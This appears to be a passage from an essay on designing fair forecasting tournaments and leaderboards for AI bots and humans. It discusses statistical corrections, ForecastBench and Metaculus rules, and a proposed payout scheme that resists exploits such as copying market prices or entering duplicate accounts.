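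An organiser testing hundreds of entries against a price or a human benchmark can use the false-positive correction that Dominus applied. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000095 for 527 entries. Dominus resampled the questions only 2,000 times, so no p-value could be smaller than 0.0005 and no entry could have passed the Bonferroni threshold. With this many entries, the Bonferroni correction requires well over 10,000 resamples.

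A leaderboard should have separate columns for entrants' own judgement and their improvement on a market price. The first column should use only questions for which entrants had no crowd forecast. The second should show how far each entry beat a price that everyone received, and its label should make clear that copying the price scores zero.

Old results should keep their original units and a version number. ForecastBench's downloadable leaderboard contained Brier scores, where lower is better, until 4 March 2026. After that it contained the Brier Index, where higher is better, under the same column names.

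### ForecastBench's wait and its autumn plans

ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a system to its main leaderboards, because Bastani and colleagues found that estimating performance reliably takes about that long. GPT-5, which first took part on 31 August 2025, was due to appear on 20 October. Rankings can still change after the wait. According to Dominus's summary of the Institute's analysis, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there after 50 days.

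Companies and journalists don't want to wait for results, so the Forecasting Research Institute publishes a preliminary leaderboard. A system can join it once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about 10 days. The institute says early ranks are fairly stable, but this leaderboard excludes market questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment complained that people were citing it as evidence that AI had caught up with superforecasters, who at the time still led on the main leaderboard. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this comparison, but its objection is fair. An early leaderboard should probably list systems alphabetically or have a title that states which questions it leaves out.

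In July, the Institute announced three changes for autumn 2026: new superforecaster forecasts, updated dataset questions, and quantile questions, which ask for the value that an outcome has a stated chance of falling below. By early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that any of these changes had happened. Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the Institute, was still citing the July result on 19 November.

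The new human forecasts matter most, because the current comparison depends on people who answered in July 2024. Good Judgment argued that another one-off round would "merely reset the clock", and proposed a continuing contest in which humans and AI systems update their forecasts on an open dashboard. A human baseline can indeed go out of date within months, since Metaculus' bots closed most of the gap with the Pros in under a year. But a continuing contest would again reward speed, unless the organiser also published a score based on forecasts at a single moment.

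### Rules of conduct

Some exploits are easier to ban than to prevent through scoring. Metaculus' 2024 bot tournament had a "no human in the loop" rule. Developers could not let their own view of a question influence the bot's forecast, and nobody could preview the bot's answers to open questions and then adjust the bot. Developers could still test the bot on closed questions and improve it during the season.

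The organiser can enforce part of a ban on developers adjusting their bots' forecasts by accepting forecasts only from software. Nobody can see whether a developer previewed a bot's answers privately, but a 90-minute window leaves little time to act on a preview. General instructions are harder to police. A developer who reads alarming news and tells the bot to expect a chaotic month changes dozens of answers without touching any single question. Allowing new code only on fixed dates would limit this, but it would also slow improvements and leave bugs unfixed for weeks.

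Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* required developers to let a staff member inspect their code and to share either the code or a description of it. Inspection is the best way to find a bot that reads the standings. It works less well on a trained model, because no one can read the model's behavior from its weights. The code a developer shows may also differ from the code that ran. Companies may not enter if they fear exposing trade secrets, which was the reason Metaculus gave in 2024 for not requiring everyone to disclose their prompts. Inspecting only prize winners and flagged bots, and rerunning each on 20 stored questions, would keep most of the benefit.

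The comment required with each forecast is weaker evidence. Adding a field for the probability before any final adjustment would make it more useful. The organiser could then immediately spot a bot that regularly turns 70% into 78%, and its developer could explain why. A dishonest developer could enter a false number, but that would be lying to the organiser rather than exploiting a gap in the rules.

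Human contests have the harder problem of telling whether people's forecasts are their own. Metaculus generally bars bots from prizes in these contests but lets people use AI tools, provided the final forecasts "reflect their own decisions and understanding". de Neufville, who works with Preseen, writes that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis, and that a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. Someone who enters a bot's forecast without reading its report breaks the rule, but their forecast is identical to that of someone who read the report and agreed with it, which is arguably allowed.

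Logs are weak evidence that someone in the human ranking is using AI, because a person with insomnia might also update forecasts at every hour of the night. A ban on AI would mostly remove the people honest enough to obey it. It seems better to admit AI-assisted humans, ask them to declare their tools, and stop treating the open human ranking as a measure of unaided people. To measure unaided people, an organiser needs a small paid group working under agreed conditions, as Metaculus has with its Pros, and should state whether the group may use AI.

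### A 300-question season, redesigned

Suppose an organiser has $50,000, 300 questions and 100 bots from different operators, similar to Metaculus' spring season. The organiser writes 200 questions that have no close match on any prediction market and pays prizes only for those. The other 100 questions come from prediction markets, and every bot receives the market price. These questions are used only for the leaderboard column that shows how much each bot improves on that price.

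Each operator starts with an equal $500. For every 0.01 by which its average Brier score beats the other operators' average, it gains $25, and for every 0.01 by which it falls short, it loses $25. The payments add up to $50,000, and nobody reaches zero unless they are 0.20 worse than the rest. This is the rule of equal shares and score gaps with the gaps counted five times over, which makes skill worth more. (If anyone does fall below zero, the organiser covers the difference from a small reserve.)

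| Choice | Exploit it addresses | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for questions without a matching market | Copying | Rewards for work on market questions |
| One sealed forecast in a 90-minute window | Late entry, constant updating, following rivals | Any test of keeping forecasts current |
| Count gaps as 50% and close entry at the start | Selective answering | Late entrants, and points lost to crashes |
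| Use only questions scheduled to end before results day | Leaning towards answers that can arrive early | Long-range questions |
| Allow at most five linked questions, and pool two seasons for the headline result | Betting on one scenario | Speed, since the result partly describes older bots |
| Pay in proportion to score gaps | Exaggerating to win money | A big first prize |
| Check identities, pay one bot per operator, and list its other entries beneath it | Several entries | Staff time and anonymity |
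| Hide standings and comments until the season ends | Protecting a lead, studying rivals | Excitement and quick feedback |
| Publish bands and reference entries | Gambling for rank | A single champion to advertise |

Metaculus currently lets competitors join its summer tournament at any time with zero points, so newcomers would lose out if entry closed. They could enter the two-week MiniBench rounds in the meantime. Two of those rounds, about 120 questions in total, could also serve as a qualifying test in which a bot has to beat a constant forecast of 50%. Without such a test, a bot that always forecast 50% would earn about $250 if its rivals averaged 0.15.

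If the 200 paid questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 91 independent questions. Assuming that the difference between two bots' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 per question, a lead of less than about 0.02 could be luck, so bots that close belong in the same band.

The twins' results under these rules are mostly reassuring. A bot that believes 70% and reports 78% on every question loses $16. An extra account whose forecasts are 0.50 worse than everyone else's earns its owner's main bot only about $13 more.

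The leaderboard fails the test in which an operator enters a second good account. An operator who gets an identical bot past the identity check collects about $490 more, while beating the field by 0.05, a large margin, earns only $125. Most of the staff time should therefore go into checking operators' identities. Lowering the equal share and paying more for score gaps would make a second account less profitable, but it would also reduce more bots' payouts to zero. Those bots would have a reason to gamble, since a worse score could not lower their payouts any further.
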